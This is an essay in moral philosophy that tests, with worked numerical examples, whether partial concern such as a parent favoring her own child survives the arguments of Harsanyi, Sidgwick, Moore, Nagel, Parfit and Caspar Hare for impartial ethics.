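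The Pareto condition also rules out caring about who carries out a rescue. Suppose a lifeguard has a 90% chance of reaching Ann, while Ann's mother, the harbor master, has an 80% chance, and the choice makes no other difference to anyone, including the mother. If the mother goes because she thinks a mother should, she violates Pareto. So does someone who keeps a promise when breaking it would be better for one person and worse for nobody. The condition conflicts with some agent-relative values, but not with giving one's own child more weight.

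### Equal weights need another premise

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get equal weights by adding anonymity, which they call the Principle of Impartiality. Under this rule, an outcome becomes no better or worse when people in it swap levels of well-being.

Suppose a single function u measures utility for both Ann and Bob, and consider two levels of well-being, x and y. Anonymity requires that

w<sub>Ann</sub>·u(x) + w<sub>Bob</sub>·u(y) = w<sub>Ann</sub>·u(y) + w<sub>Bob</sub>·u(x),

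which rearranges to (w<sub>Ann</sub> − w<sub>Bob</sub>)·(u(x) − u(y)) = 0. If u(x) and u(y) differ, the weights must be equal. The harbor master fails this test, since saving Ann while Bob drowns is worth 10 to her and the reverse is worth 1. But anonymity is just what it means for a preference to be impartial. A critic who uses it against her has assumed the conclusion.

Some impartial preferences violate the axioms. Suppose the harbor master has one rope and two strangers to throw it to, Bob and Carl. With equal weights, throwing it to Bob, throwing it to Carl and tossing a coin are equally good. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both men a chance. Peter Diamond raised this objection to Harsanyi in 1967. Being indifferent between the two throws but preferring the coin toss violates independence, so a concern for fairness can conflict with the axioms more than favoring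 a daughter does.

### What "equal" means

Equal weights also require a way of comparing one person's utility with another's. The zero point and unit of each person's utility function are arbitrary, so we can double the numbers on Bob's scale without changing anything about Bob. If we also halve his weight, the harbor master's ranking stays the same.

| Ann's scale, drowned to unharmed | Bob's scale, drowned to unharmed | Weights (Ann, Bob) | Value of saving Ann | Value of saving Bob |
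|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 10, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 10, ½ | 10 | 1 |
| 0 to 10 | 0 to 1 | 1, 1 | 10 | 1 |

All three rows describe the same woman, and in the last row she gives everyone a weight of one. Any evaluator who meets Harsanyi's premises can claim to do the same by choosing suitable units. To call the woman partial, we have to say that coming out unharmed rather than drowning matters as much *to Ann* as it does *to Bob*. Neither person's own ranking contains that comparison.

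Sen objected to Harsanyi's approach partly on these grounds. According to Mongin (1994), Sen wanted a foundation for utilitarianism in which individual utilities could be formulated independently and the weights did not change with them.

Harsanyi thought that a rational and impartial person must act as if she made such comparisons, even if the facts do not settle them. But this gives us no standard for criticizing the harbor master, because she too acts as if she compared Ann and Bob and found that Ann had ten times as much at stake. We would need a common measure from somewhere else. One old proposal, which assumes that well-being is pleasure, is to count the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that a more sensitive person would then gain more from the same improvement in income.

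### Choosing without knowing who you are

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), published two years before the aggregation theorem, gives an argument that seems to lead directly to equal weights. A chooser must rank societies without knowing which person she will be, and she has an equal chance of being anyone. If she maximizes expected utility in a society of n people, she ranks outcomes by (1/n)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ), where Uᵢ is her utility for being person i. Harsanyi later added the condition that when she imagines being Ann, she takes on Ann's tastes and ranks outcomes as Ann would. John Rawls made a similar idea famous as the veil of ignorance, but his choosers are not allowed to use probabilities, and they try to make the worst position as good as possible.

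*Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Harsanyi's claim that rational impersonal preferences must follow this average "without any additional ethical postulates". But Harsanyi defines an impersonal preference as one that a person would have if they had an equal chance of being anyone, so his definition already contains an ethical postulate.

This result depends on the chooser having an equal chance of being each person. Suppose instead that she has a 10/19 chance of being Ann and a 1/19 chance of being each of the nine strangers on the sandbar. She then survives with probability 10/19 if the boat goes to Ann and 9/19 if it goes to the strangers. She sends it to Ann, as the harbor master does, without violating any axiom. Rationality determines what she should do given her chances, but it doesn't require those chances to be equal.

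Even an equal chance of being Ann or Bob doesn't guarantee them equal weight, because the chooser must also place their lives on one scale of her own. Taking on Ann's tastes fixes how the chooser ranks gambles over Ann's life, but not how much is at stake in it compared with Bob's. A chooser who thought that drowning as Ann was ten times as bad as drowning as Bob would favor Ann despite the equal chances. To rule out such a chooser, we again need a comparison of well-being that doesn't depend on whose it is.

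The harbor master also knows who she is, so she can agree that the ignorant chooser would save the nine strangers and still ask why she should do the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk find it plausible to equate what is better with what such a chooser would prefer. Their reason is that doing so expresses ethical impartiality, which supports the move only for someone who already wants an impartial ranking.

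### An ethics centered on other people

Harsanyi's theorem is most persuasive as an argument for impartial ethics when it starts from an aim, such as that of some effective altruists, who want their ethics to depend on what other people need rather than on their own attachments. A donor with this aim decides whose lives matter and assumes that some states of the world are better for each of those people than others. She accepts expected utility because she wants a ranking that nobody could exploit, and she accepts Pareto because she is trying to help people.

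She is now committed to a weighted sum, even if she has said nothing about equality. If a million strangers have the same weight and stand to gain the same amount, helping all of them is a million times as good as helping one. Most of us don't feel this way. We may care a great deal about one drowning child without caring twice as much about two million as about one million.

The argument also limits how partial people can be. Like Tom's mother, the harbor master must leave her own child if enough strangers are in danger, and giving her child more weight only raises the number of strangers required. For a donor choosing between a theater in her own town and mosquito nets for hundreds of millions of people abroad, a very wide range of weights will give the same answer as equal weights. In such cases, coherence and a little concern for strangers bring her close to what an impartial donor would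 do.

But the theorem sets no upper limit on a weight. A parent who gave her child as much weight as a hundred billion strangers combined would be coherent and respect Pareto, even though there are not enough people alive to outweigh the child.

None of the donor's steps makes her values impartial. Her list of people who matter could include only humans, or only her compatriots. She judges what is good for each person separately, expected utility allows any weights, and Pareto applies only when nobody loses. Only the aim she started with stops her from favoring her own town. That aim also gives her a good reason to accept anonymity, but the harbor master doesn't share the aim.

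### Does the sum measure welfare?

Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection, that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't support utilitarianism even if all its premises are true. The utilities in the sum represent how good gambles are for each person, and they need not be proportional to well-being.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate this with a utility equal to the square root of well-being. Suppose we can give two people 5 units of well-being each, or give one of them 10 and the other none. Total well-being is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent. The sum of utilities is √5 + √5, or about 4.5, in the equal case and √10, or about 3.2, in the unequal one. An evaluator who ranks the options by this sum satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises but prefers the equal split. She is a prioritarian, meaning she thinks a benefit matters more if it goes to someone worse off.

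In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory. Calling one box twice the size of another could mean that its sides are twice as long or that its volume is twice as great, and doubling the sides multiplies the volume by eight. On her view, the early utilitarians' talk of adding up happiness was similarly indeterminate. Harsanyi chose one measure and asked whether utilitarianism was true on it, so he was not confusing utility with some other quantity.

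This reply works only if "well-being" didn't already refer to some other measure. One candidate is a measure based on comparing changes directly, without gambles, for example by judging that recovering from blindness is a bigger improvement than recovering from deafness. If people had this measure in mind all along, Sen and Weymark are right to ask for a further argument that the two measures agree.

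The harbor master does not have to take a side in this dispute. Taking the square root of everyone's well-being treats Ann and Bob alike, so prioritarians are as impartial as utilitarians. The harbor master favors Ann whether she applies her weight of ten to well-being or to its square root.

### Doing what is best for everybody

The Pareto condition is controversial when applied to prospects rather than final results. Caspar Hare defends a version of it in *Should We Wish Well to All?* (2016). He notes that some egalitarian, prioritarian and deontological theories imply that a person should sometimes not do what is best in expectation for everyone, and he argues that these theories are mistaken.

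*People in Suitcases* (Kowalczyk 2022) gives a small version of Hare's main case. Ann, Bob and Carl are trapped in three suitcases. Two are on a track in the path of a runaway trolley, and the third is on a footbridge above. Pushing a lever will topple it onto the track, killing the person inside but stopping the trolley before it reaches the other two. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. Each person has a 2/3 chance of dying if you do nothing and a 1/3 chance if you push the lever.

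Many people think it is wrong to kill one person as a means of saving two. Hare considers the people one at a time. If you were dealing only with Ann, it would be fine to act in her expected interests, and pushing halves her risk of death. The same is true of Bob and Carl. Dealing with the group may consist of dealing with each person individually, so Hare concludes that it is fine to push.

In *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, Mahtani argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. Pushing is better for Ann, Bob and Carl, but it is certain death for "the person on the footbridge", who is one of them. Unless we say which names or descriptions count, "better for everybody" is not well defined. Kowalczyk thinks a version of the ex ante Pareto principle that uses objective chances would avoid the problem.

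The harbor master agrees with Hare about the shuffled suitcases. With weights of 10 for Ann and 1 each for Bob and Carl, pushing is worth 12 × 2/3 = 8 to her and doing nothing is worth 12 × 1/3 = 4. If everyone can see that Ann is on the footbridge, pushing is worse for Ann and better for Bob and Carl, so neither option is best for everybody. An impartial evaluator who counts survivors would still push. The harbor master wouldn't, because Ann's life is worth 10 to her and the other two lives together are worth 2.

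Hare's principle does not settle this case. Kowalczyk reports that Hare would permit either choice because, once we know the rich detail of the lives involved, the reasons on each side are incommensurable, meaning that neither side's are stronger, but they are not equal either. Hare suggests not intervening as a tiebreaker. Kieran Setiya objects that the ethics of the case would be the same if the three people were perfect duplicates of one another.

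Kowalczyk then adds a delay. You must start pushing at noon, without knowing who is where. At one o'clock everyone looks out, and you may stop before the suitcase falls, but the person on the footbridge will then see how close they came to dying and be mildly traumatized. If you push only while it is in everyone's interest, you will start at noon and stop at one, whoever is on the footbridge. Two people die, as they would have if you had done nothing, and the third is frightened needlessly. Hare's view permits the same sequence.

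The harbor master would plan differently. The table shows what each plan is worth to her:

| Person on the footbridge | Do nothing | Push to the end | Push, but stop if it is Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 2 | 10, less Ann's fright |
| Bob | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Carl | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Average | 4 | 8 | a little under 10.7 |

She prefers the last plan at noon and still wants to carry it out at one o'clock, whatever she learns. Compared with doing nothing, the plan raises Ann's chance of survival from 1/3 to 1 and leaves Bob's and Carl's at 1/3. An impartial evaluator would push to the end, which gives each of the three a 2/3 chance.

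## Arguments that partial values contradict or defeat themselves

Harsanyi's premises allow the harbor master to favor her daughter. Other philosophers have argued more directly that partial values contradict themselves or undermine their own aims. Most of them started with egoism, the most extreme kind of partiality. An argument that defeats egoism might also work against milder partiality, such as that of a mother who gives her son's interests ten times the weight of a stranger's.

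### Sidgwick's two principles

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1907), Sidgwick looked for a proof that an egoist ought to aim at everyone's happiness, but concluded that a careful egoist could escape it. The proof works on an egoist who says that his own happiness is part of what is good for the universe as a whole, because a critic can reply that the same amount of happiness in somebody else is just as good. But the egoist can instead claim only that his happiness is the rational end *for him*. Sidgwick took this reply seriously. He thought that the difference between one person and another was real, and that each of us is concerned with his own life in a way that he is not concerned with anyone else's. He saw no way to prove that this difference should not decide what a person ultimately aims at.

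Sidgwick could not give up benevolence either. That he ought to do what he believed best for universal happiness seemed to him as certain as an axiom of arithmetic. The two principles agree in practice only if serving everyone's happiness always serves one's own, so he looked for evidence that it does. Helping people is often pleasant, but someone who works among people in bitter and lasting distress, which he can only partly relieve, will probably be less happy than he would be in another job. Others may have to work alone for results they will never see. A God who rewarded benevolence would make the two principles agree, but Sidgwick had no clear intuition that anyone would reward him for doing his duty.

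Without such a reward, Sidgwick thought, practical reason would be "divided against itself" whenever duty and self-interest conflicted, and non-rational impulses would have to decide between them. This is his "dualism of practical reason". Sidgwick also examined a third method of ethics, intuitionism, but Skorupski notes in *Three Methods and a Dualism* that he grounded only egoism and impartialism in practical reason.

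The contradiction arises only for someone who accepts both principles and lets neither outweigh the other. Pure egoists and pure utilitarians avoid it, and so does Tom's mother, who cares about both her son and strangers but uses a fixed weight of ten to settle every conflict between them.

### Can each person's good be the only good?

G. E. Moore studied under Sidgwick at Cambridge and found his lectures "rather dull", according to Skelton (2019), in *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development*. He also thought that Sidgwick had let the egoist off too easily. In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), Moore argues that egoism is self-contradictory:

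1. When I call something "my own good", the thing can be mine, as a pleasure can, but its goodness cannot be. Nothing is good privately, for one person only.
2. So if I have a reason to aim at my own happiness, the reason must be that it is good absolutely that I should be happy.
3. Everyone else then has as much reason as I do to aim at my happiness.
4. If my happiness is the *only* thing I ought to aim at for its own sake, it must be the only good thing there is.
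5. The egoist says the same about each person's happiness. An immense number of different things are then each the only good thing, which is impossible.

Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, replies to Moore that an egoist can agree that an experience of yours is just as good as a similar experience of his. The egoist claims only that each person has a duty to produce good experiences in himself and no direct duty to produce them in others. On this view there are as many ultimate ends as there are people. Egoism therefore contradicts Moore's assumption that there must be a single state of affairs at which everyone ought to aim, but it is not self-contradictory.

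Broad adds that Moore's argument would prove too much, because it would also count against extreme altruism, the view that each person should aim only at the good of everyone else. Extreme altruists have different ultimate ends, since each person's end excludes their own good. If it were contradictory for each person to have a separate end, extreme altruism would be as incoherent as egoism.

Moore also criticized Sidgwick's appeal to God, arguing that no change in the facts can remove a contradiction. If "my happiness is the sole good" contradicts "everyone's happiness is the sole good", it does so even when the same conduct produces both my happiness and everyone's. Moore is right about claims of that form. But if we follow Broad and read the two principles as instructions, Sidgwick's appeal makes sense, because whether two instructions conflict can depend on the facts. For example, "walk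 north" and "walk toward the river" conflict only where the river isn't to the north.

Broad did think that one further premise would defeat egoism, namely that the right act is always the one with the best consequences overall. Suppose I can gain 5 units of well-being at a cost of 4 to you, or gain 4 at a cost of only 1. The first act adds 1 unit to the total and the second adds 3, but egoism tells me to do the first. Anyone who finds the premise self-evident must therefore reject egoism, and must also reject the mother's choice at the river. But someone who thinks that she ought to save Tom already denies the premise, so consistency alone can't make him accept it.

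Broad thought that common sense accepts none of the pure theories and instead holds what he called "self-referential altruism". On this view we owe something to everyone but more to our parents, children, friends and benefactors, and we owe it to them directly because of who they are to us. He defined one obligation as more urgent than another if we should secure a certain minimum for the first person before considering the second. Taken literally, this gives the first person absolute priority until they reach the minimum, which violates continuity, as the egoist with his cup of coffee did. Giving the first person's interests a large but finite weight below the minimum would avoid the problem.

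Even if Moore were right, his argument would not apply to named partiality. The human-loving Martian proposes a single end for everybody, so he never claims that several things are each the only good.

### One person among others

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that we already treat our own reasons as reasons for other people. Korsgaard's *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) explains Nagel's central idea with a case in which I am tormenting a stranger and someone asks how I would like it if a stranger did the same to me. I would dislike it and also resent it, and in resenting it I would think that my tormentor had a reason to stop, namely that I disliked it. But I am no one in particular to him, so if my dislike gives him a reason, it does so because it is a *person's* dislike. The stranger's dislike therefore gives me a reason too.

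Nagel concluded that whenever something gives one person a reason, everyone has a corresponding reason. He held that anyone who denies this fails to see themselves as one person among others who are equally real.

Broad's egoist can reject the step about resentment in Nagel's argument. He would dislike being tormented and would try to stop it, but he already accepts that other people have no direct duty to promote his good, so he need not think his tormentor has a reason to stop. Few of us could consistently think this way, and Nagel's argument has force against anyone who expects others to care about his pain while he ignores theirs.

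The mother on the river bank is not such a person. She agrees that she has a reason to save Sam and Ruth, but the argument doesn't determine how strong that reason is compared with her reason to save Tom. She might count each child's life as worth 1 because it is a person's life, and Tom's as worth a further 9 because he is her son. Everyone shares the first kind of reason, but only Tom's family has the second. Nagel later accepted this possibility. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he wrote that the argument establishes an objective reason corresponding to each subjective one, but that the subjective reasons may keep some independent force.

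Even if reasons are shared, they may not add up. Korsgaard distinguishes two ways of understanding a reason that holds for everyone. On the first, happiness has value independently of anyone's interest in it, and two people's happiness is better than one's. On the second, which she prefers, my happiness matters to you because it matters to me and we share each other's ends. Two people's happiness is then good for each of them, but the sum is not good for anyone, so it is natural to deny that the sum is a value. Someone who understood reasons in this second way could share the reasons of all three drowning children and still not conclude that two deaths are worse than one.

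In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel went further and accepted some reasons that hold only for the agent. Korsgaard describes three kinds:

- *Reasons of autonomy* come from a person's own projects. A man who wants to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to make the climb, but his wanting to do so doesn't give anyone else a reason to help him.
- *Deontological reasons* forbid a person to do certain things, such as lie or kill, even when doing them would have better results.
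- *Reasons of obligation* come from ties to parents, children, spouses and fellow members of a community. A child's happiness can be the most important thing in the world to a parent who doesn't think the child is objectively more important than any other.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Nagel was less confident about the third kind of reason and thought a purely agent-neutral theory might accommodate it. The mother's reason to save Tom is of this kind, so Nagel's change of mind supports her less firmly than it supports the climber.

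MacIntosh (2001), in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, uses decision theory to criticize Nagel's original theory. Nagel had argued that reasons are timeless as well as impersonal, so that a desire is rational only if it aims at something good by a standard that never changes. MacIntosh tests this with a case from Gregory Kavka. The leader of a nuclear power wants to minimize harm. An enemy will probably attack unless she sincerely wants to retaliate, and the enemy can detect a bluff. Retaliation would be useless, because it would kill half the world after the other half was already dead.

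Under Nagel's standard, she should now acquire the desire to retaliate, because doing so best prevents harm, but she should also not acquire it, because it aims at something bad. MacIntosh concludes that no standard of this kind can always determine what to do, and that the desires a person should have depend on their situation and earlier desires. In a footnote he extends the point from times to persons. If timeless reasons gave everyone the same desires, and only one person then faced a case like the leader's, that person would rationally come to want something different from everyone else.

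A defender of Nagel can reply that a desire may be useful to have without being rational, just as a false belief may be useful. MacIntosh answers that the theory still implies two verdicts on the *act* of acquiring the desire. Nagel could drop the second verdict and judge every act, including that one, by its results alone.

MacIntosh objects that an act has to come from the agent's own attitudes, so a theory of which acts are rational also implies which attitudes are rational.

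MacIntosh's own theory doesn't favor impartial values or partial ones. On this theory, a person with no preferences may acquire any, and she should then keep them unless changing them would better serve the preferences she already has. Tom's mother should normally go on favoring Tom, because she is more likely to save him if she does. A utilitarian should normally remain one for the same kind of reason. Kavka's leader begins with an impartial wish to minimize harm, so her case shows that impartial people can also have reason to abandon their values.

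### Rules without names

The philosopher R. M. Hare (not Caspar Hare) tried to derive impartial concern from the form of moral judgments. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), he held that moral judgments are universalizable. If I say that I ought to do something, I must accept the same judgment about every case with the same general features, including cases in which I am the one who suffers. General features are those we can state without names or words such as "I" and "my".

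"Everyone should save Tom" fails this test because it contains a name, but "Each parent should save his or her own child" passes. The mother can agree that if she were a child on the far bank, the woman on the near side should still save her own son. She would hate to be that child, but she would not be contradicting herself. "Humans count for more than Martians" also passes, since "human" is a general term, so the Martian who favors humans can do so consistently.

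R. M. Hare knew that ruling out names would not be enough. He added that to accept a moral judgment is to want people to act on it, and that fully imagining Sam's position means acquiring a wish, as strong as Sam's, to be saved if one were Sam. Once the mother has imagined every position, she has a wish matching each person's, and she must find the judgment that best satisfies them on balance. Suppose each child's wish to live has a strength of 10, and each child has one parent, whose wish for the child to live has a strength of 6. Saving Tom satisfies wishes with a total strength of 16, and saving Sam and Ruth satisfies wishes with a total of 32, so she should swim to the far bank.

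This gives the impartial answer because she pools all the wishes at equal strength. But she can have a wish about what should happen if she were Sam and still want something else as Tom's mother. She needs a reason to give the first kind of wish as much weight as the second, just as the harbor master needed a reason to adopt the ranking of someone who didn't know who she was.

R. M. Hare also described a Nazi so fanatical that he sincerely wants others to kill him if he turns out to be Jewish. The Nazi is consistent, and Hare could only reply that hardly anyone has wishes that strong. By the same arithmetic, a mother could endorse saving Tom if she cared enough about parents protecting their own children to outweigh the difference of 16. She could also decline to make a moral judgment and say only that she prefers Tom to live. Hare accepted that a person could do this without contradiction.

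### Two parents with the wrong medicine

Even if each parent can consistently favor his or her own child, parents may do badly when they all do it. Parfit (1979) argues in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* that this is a problem for the ordinary view that we have special duties to our own children. In his example, each of two parents can spare either his own child a smaller harm or the other's child a larger one. If both protect their own child, both children suffer the larger harm.

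Suppose Tom and Sam have different illnesses, and each will be in pain for ten days without treatment. Each parent has one dose of medicine, and each happens to have the kind that works better on the other boy. A dose spares the parent's own child four days of pain or the other child six. The parents are strangers and cannot communicate. The table shows how many days of pain each boy suffers:

| | Sam's father treats Sam | Sam's father treats Tom |
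|---|---|---|
| **Tom's mother treats Tom** | Tom 6, Sam 6 | Tom 0, Sam 10 |
| **Tom's mother treats Sam** | Tom 10, Sam 0 | Tom 4, Sam 4 |

Tom suffers four days less if his mother treats him, whatever Sam's father does. She gives Tom's suffering ten times the weight of Sam's, so she counts treating Tom as a gain of 40 and not treating Sam as a loss of 6. Sam's father reasons the same way, and each boy suffers for six days. If each parent had treated the other's child, each boy would have suffered for only four. Mild partiality would not have caused this, because a parent who gives their own child less than 1.5 times (6/4) the weight of the other child will treat the other child.

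Parfit calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" when it is certain that, if everyone successfully follows it, each person's aims under the theory will be worse achieved than if nobody had. Adams (1989) quotes this definition alongside that of an "indirectly individually self-defeating" theory, where a person who tries to achieve the theory's aims achieves them less well. A mother who worries so much about Tom that she makes him ill has this second problem, and she has a reason of her own to change. The mother with the medicine doesn't, because the treatment does make Tom better off.

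Her situation is also unlike a money pump. The job candidate could have kept his first contract for free by refusing every trade, so his own choices cost him $60. The mother controls only the row of the table, and the top row serves her aims better in either column. To reach the outcome in which each boy suffers for four days, she would need Sam's father to change columns. The group has lost something that both members wanted, but neither member chose an option that served his or her own aims worse than another available one. The verdict may differ when one person makes both choices at different times, as with people who are partial to the present, whom Parfit also discusses.

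Parfit's objection is stronger against a moral code. A code is supposed to tell all of us how to act, so a code about caring for children seems defective if everyone's children do worse when everyone obeys it. Parfit thinks that its defenders should revise it so that parents in such cases do what is better for all their children. This is a good argument for a parent who wants a shared code. But it assumes that a morality should work well when everyone follows it, and a mother who merely prefers Tom isn't offering a code to anyone. Even the revised code would let her save Tom at the river, because nobody on the far bank could save him in return.

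The loss doesn't depend on agent-relativity either. Suppose Tom's mother thinks that everyone should count Tom ten times, and Sam's father thinks that everyone should count Sam ten times. Each theory is agent-neutral, and neither is self-defeating in Parfit's sense. If both parents followed the mother's theory, they would both treat Tom and achieve exactly what it aims at. But because they hold different theories, they end up in the top left corner of the table again. The loss comes from their wanting different things, so two impartial people who disagreed about how much priority to give the worst off could suffer it too.

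### If the parents could bind themselves

If the parents can meet and sign a contract that a court will enforce, they will agree to treat each other's children. The mother signs because Tom will suffer for four days instead of six, and she would sign even if she didn't care about Sam at all.

Without a court, the mother may have to change what she wants. MacIntosh describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which others will cooperate with me only if I come to prefer keeping agreements to getting the shortest sentence. My original preference then gives me a reason to replace it. If Sam's father could read the mother's mind, she too might have a reason to start valuing her promises for their own sake. That would make her a more reliable partner, but it would give her no reason to start caring equally about children whose parents had promised her nothing.

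Agents who expect to deal with each other many times could agree on a single policy for all future cases. If they have the same beliefs and can use lotteries to choose between policies, any agreement that cannot be improved for one without making it worse for another maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. This has the same form as Harsanyi's sum, with the parents' utilities in place of each person's welfare. Suppose each parent counts his or her own child ten times and every other child once, and Ruth's parents are not at the meeting:

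| Who sets the policy | Weight on Tom | Weight on Sam | Weight on Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's mother | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam's father | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both, with equal weight | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Both, with the mother's utility counted three times | 31 | 13 | 4 |

The third row looks impartial between Tom and Sam, although neither parent is. But Ruth gets less than a fifth of the weight given to either boy, and she would have got none if the parents had cared only about their own sons.

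The weights depend on what each side can do without the other. Suppose a charity will pay $100 for the boys' treatment if both parents sign the same division of the money. The days of pain a boy is spared equal the square root of the dollars spent on him, so $25 spares him five days and $100 spares him ten. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each parent cares only about his or her own son. If T and S are the days of pain that Tom and Sam are spared, the possible deals satisfy T² + S² = 100.

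John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the deal with the largest product of gains, measured from what each would get without a deal. If both boys would otherwise get nothing, the parents maximize T × S. They do this by splitting the money evenly, which spares each boy about 7.1 days and also maximizes T + S.

Now suppose that if the talks fail, the mother can take Tom to another doctor, who will spare him 3.5 days. The parents then maximize (T − 3.5) × S. Tom gets $64 and Sam gets $36, which spares Tom eight days and Sam six. The product is 4.5 × 6 = 27, compared with about 25.3 for an even split. The new deal maximizes 4T + 3S. Tom's weight used to equal Sam's and is now a third larger because his mother has a better fallback, even though neither boy's illness has changed.

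If the charity needed only the mother's signature, she would take the whole $100 for Tom, and Sam's weight would be zero, because Sam's father would have nothing to offer her. Animals and people not yet born have nothing to offer in any bargain, so they get only as much weight as the bargainers already wanted to give them. An impartial policy would give Sam the same weight whether or not his father's signature was needed.

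### Where partial feelings come from

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer try to break Sidgwick's tie by asking why egoism and partiality seem reasonable to us. *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane 2014) reports their claim that evolution discredits moral views that give extra weight to a person's own interests or attachments, but not universal benevolence. Parents who favored their own children left more descendants, so we would probably find such favoritism reasonable whether or not it was. Equal concern for distant strangers would not have helped anyone's genes in the same way. If such concern still seems right to us on reflection, that is more likely to be because we reached it by reasoning.

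Broad had made a more cautious argument of this kind in *Self and Others*. He suggests that even if impartiality were true, powerful historical causes would make restricted forms of altruism seem true to most people. He concludes only that common sense's rejection of impartiality is not a conclusive objection to it. This conclusion needs much less support than the claim that the origins of partial intuitions discredit them.

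Kahane grants Lazari-Radek and Singer their premises and argues that their conclusion is still self-defeating. Universal benevolence requires giving everyone's good equal weight, but to apply it we also need to know what is good or bad for people. The conviction that suffering is bad is an obvious candidate for an evolutionary explanation, because animals that avoided injury left more descendants. If such an explanation discredits partiality, it discredits this conviction too, and a utilitarian then has equal concern for everyone but no reason to relieve anyone's pain. If the conviction can be defended despite its origin, the argument against partiality fails. Kahane advises utilitarians not to use evolutionary debunking arguments at all.

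A utilitarian might answer that we know suffering is bad by experiencing it, whereas nobody experiences the greater importance of their own child in the same way. The two convictions would then have different support, but that difference would have to come from what experience can tell us about value rather than from the evolutionary story.

Either way, the argument is about whether we should trust certain beliefs. It could trouble a mother who saves Tom because she believes that reason requires parents to favor their own children. A mother who saves him because she loves him can accept that natural selection explains her love without making her preferences any less consistent.

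## Caspar Hare's arguments from transitive preference to impartial concern

Caspar Hare, who defended pushing the lever in the suitcase case, asks Tom's mother to accept only transitivity, which she already does, and minimal benevolence. Minimal benevolence is the principle that a decent person prefers an outcome that is better for someone and worse for no one. It is close to Harsanyi's Pareto condition, which did not yield equal weights without anonymity. Hare tries to get something like anonymity from these two premises alone, by comparing outcomes that people don't normally compare.

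### The same child in a pond and in a famine

Hare's simpler argument, which he published in 2007 and returned to in his book *The Limits of Kindness* (2013), is about distance. The argument builds on Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who can save a child from drowning in a pond with little sacrifice. Singer argues that we have just as much reason to give money to save children abroad. Most people would wade into the pond, but many don't give the money. Hare argues that a decent person who treats the two cases differently will have irrational preferences.

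Suppose a walker cares about her own welfare and that of a boy called Ned. If Ned is drowning beside her, she puts great weight on his interests, because she "can't have nearby children dying for want of help". If he is starving on another continent, she puts more weight on her own interests, because she can't solve all the world's problems. Richard Chappell quotes this set-up in *Dominance Arguments and Singer's Pond* (2014) and explains that the argument works because Ned's life if she saves him would be happier in the famine case than in the pond case, and his death if she doesn't would be worse. Helping requires the same sacrifice from her in both cases.

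She then has four preferences:

1. She prefers saving Ned from the famine to saving him from the pond. Her costs are the same, and he has a happier life.
2. She prefers saving him from the pond to leaving him in it, because he is near.
3. She prefers leaving him in the pond to leaving him in the famine. She pays nothing in either case, and starving is a worse death.
4. She prefers leaving him in the famine to saving him from it, because he is far away.

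These preferences form a cycle, like the job candidate's. If she keeps the first three, transitivity requires her to prefer saving Ned from the famine, so she has to give up the fourth.

But she could give up something else. Suppose her utility is her own welfare plus Ned's multiplied by a weight, which is 1 when he is near and 0.05 when he is far away:

| State of affairs | Her welfare | Ned's welfare | Weight on Ned | Her utility |
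|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saves Ned from the pond | −1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Leaves Ned in the pond | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Saves Ned from the famine | −1 | 9 | 0.05 | −0.55 |
| Leaves Ned in the famine | 0 | −2 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

This walker saves Ned from the pond and leaves him in the famine. She ranks the four states 7, −0.1, −0.55 and −1, so her preferences contain no cycle and nobody can money-pump her. But she no longer has preferences 1 and 3. She would rather save Ned from the pond than from the famine, although he would be happier after the famine and she would pay the same. If she isn't going to help him, she would rather he starved far away than drowned nearby, although starving is worse for him.

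If the axioms are the test, it is hard to find anything irrational in this. The walker treats "Ned drowns here" and "Ned starves there" as different outcomes, which she may do unless rationality requires her to ignore distance. She does seem unkind, because she would have Ned die more painfully so that he does not die near her. Most of us would not want our preferences to depend on distance in this way, as Chappell points out to a commenter who thinks that a person may prefer anything at all. Hare concludes that nobody can be both decent and rational while helping only those nearby. He does not claim that rationality alone rules this out, and the table shows that it doesn't.

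The conflict also arises outside charity. In *On Dominance and Context-Dependence in Decisions Involving Multiple Attributes*, Pattanaik and Xu (2012) consider anyone who judges options by several criteria. Such a person might prefer an option that is better on one criterion and no worse on the others, and otherwise weigh the criteria according to the context. Pattanaik and Xu show that these two habits conflict, given transitivity and a weak form of continuity. The walker's two criteria are her own welfare and Ned's, and the context is how far away he is.

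She can restore preferences 1 and 3 by using the same weight at both distances, but this weight need not be 1. With a single weight w on Ned, she saves him from the pond if −1 + 8w > −w, or w > 1/9. She saves him from the famine if −1 + 9w > −2w, or w > 1/11. So if she gives Ned enough weight to wade into the pond, she also gives him enough to send the money. At a weight of 0.12 she does both, while counting her own welfare more than eight times as much as Ned's. At 0.05 she does neither. Her preferences are still transitive, and she still prefers whatever is better for Ned when her own loss is the same, so only the judgment that a decent person would wade in rules out this lower weight.

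If Hare's argument works, it shows that the walker shouldn't discount Ned for being far away. It doesn't rule out favoring herself. It also doesn't rule out Tom's mother favoring Tom, because she would give him ten times the usual weight whether he was in a nearby pond or a distant famine.

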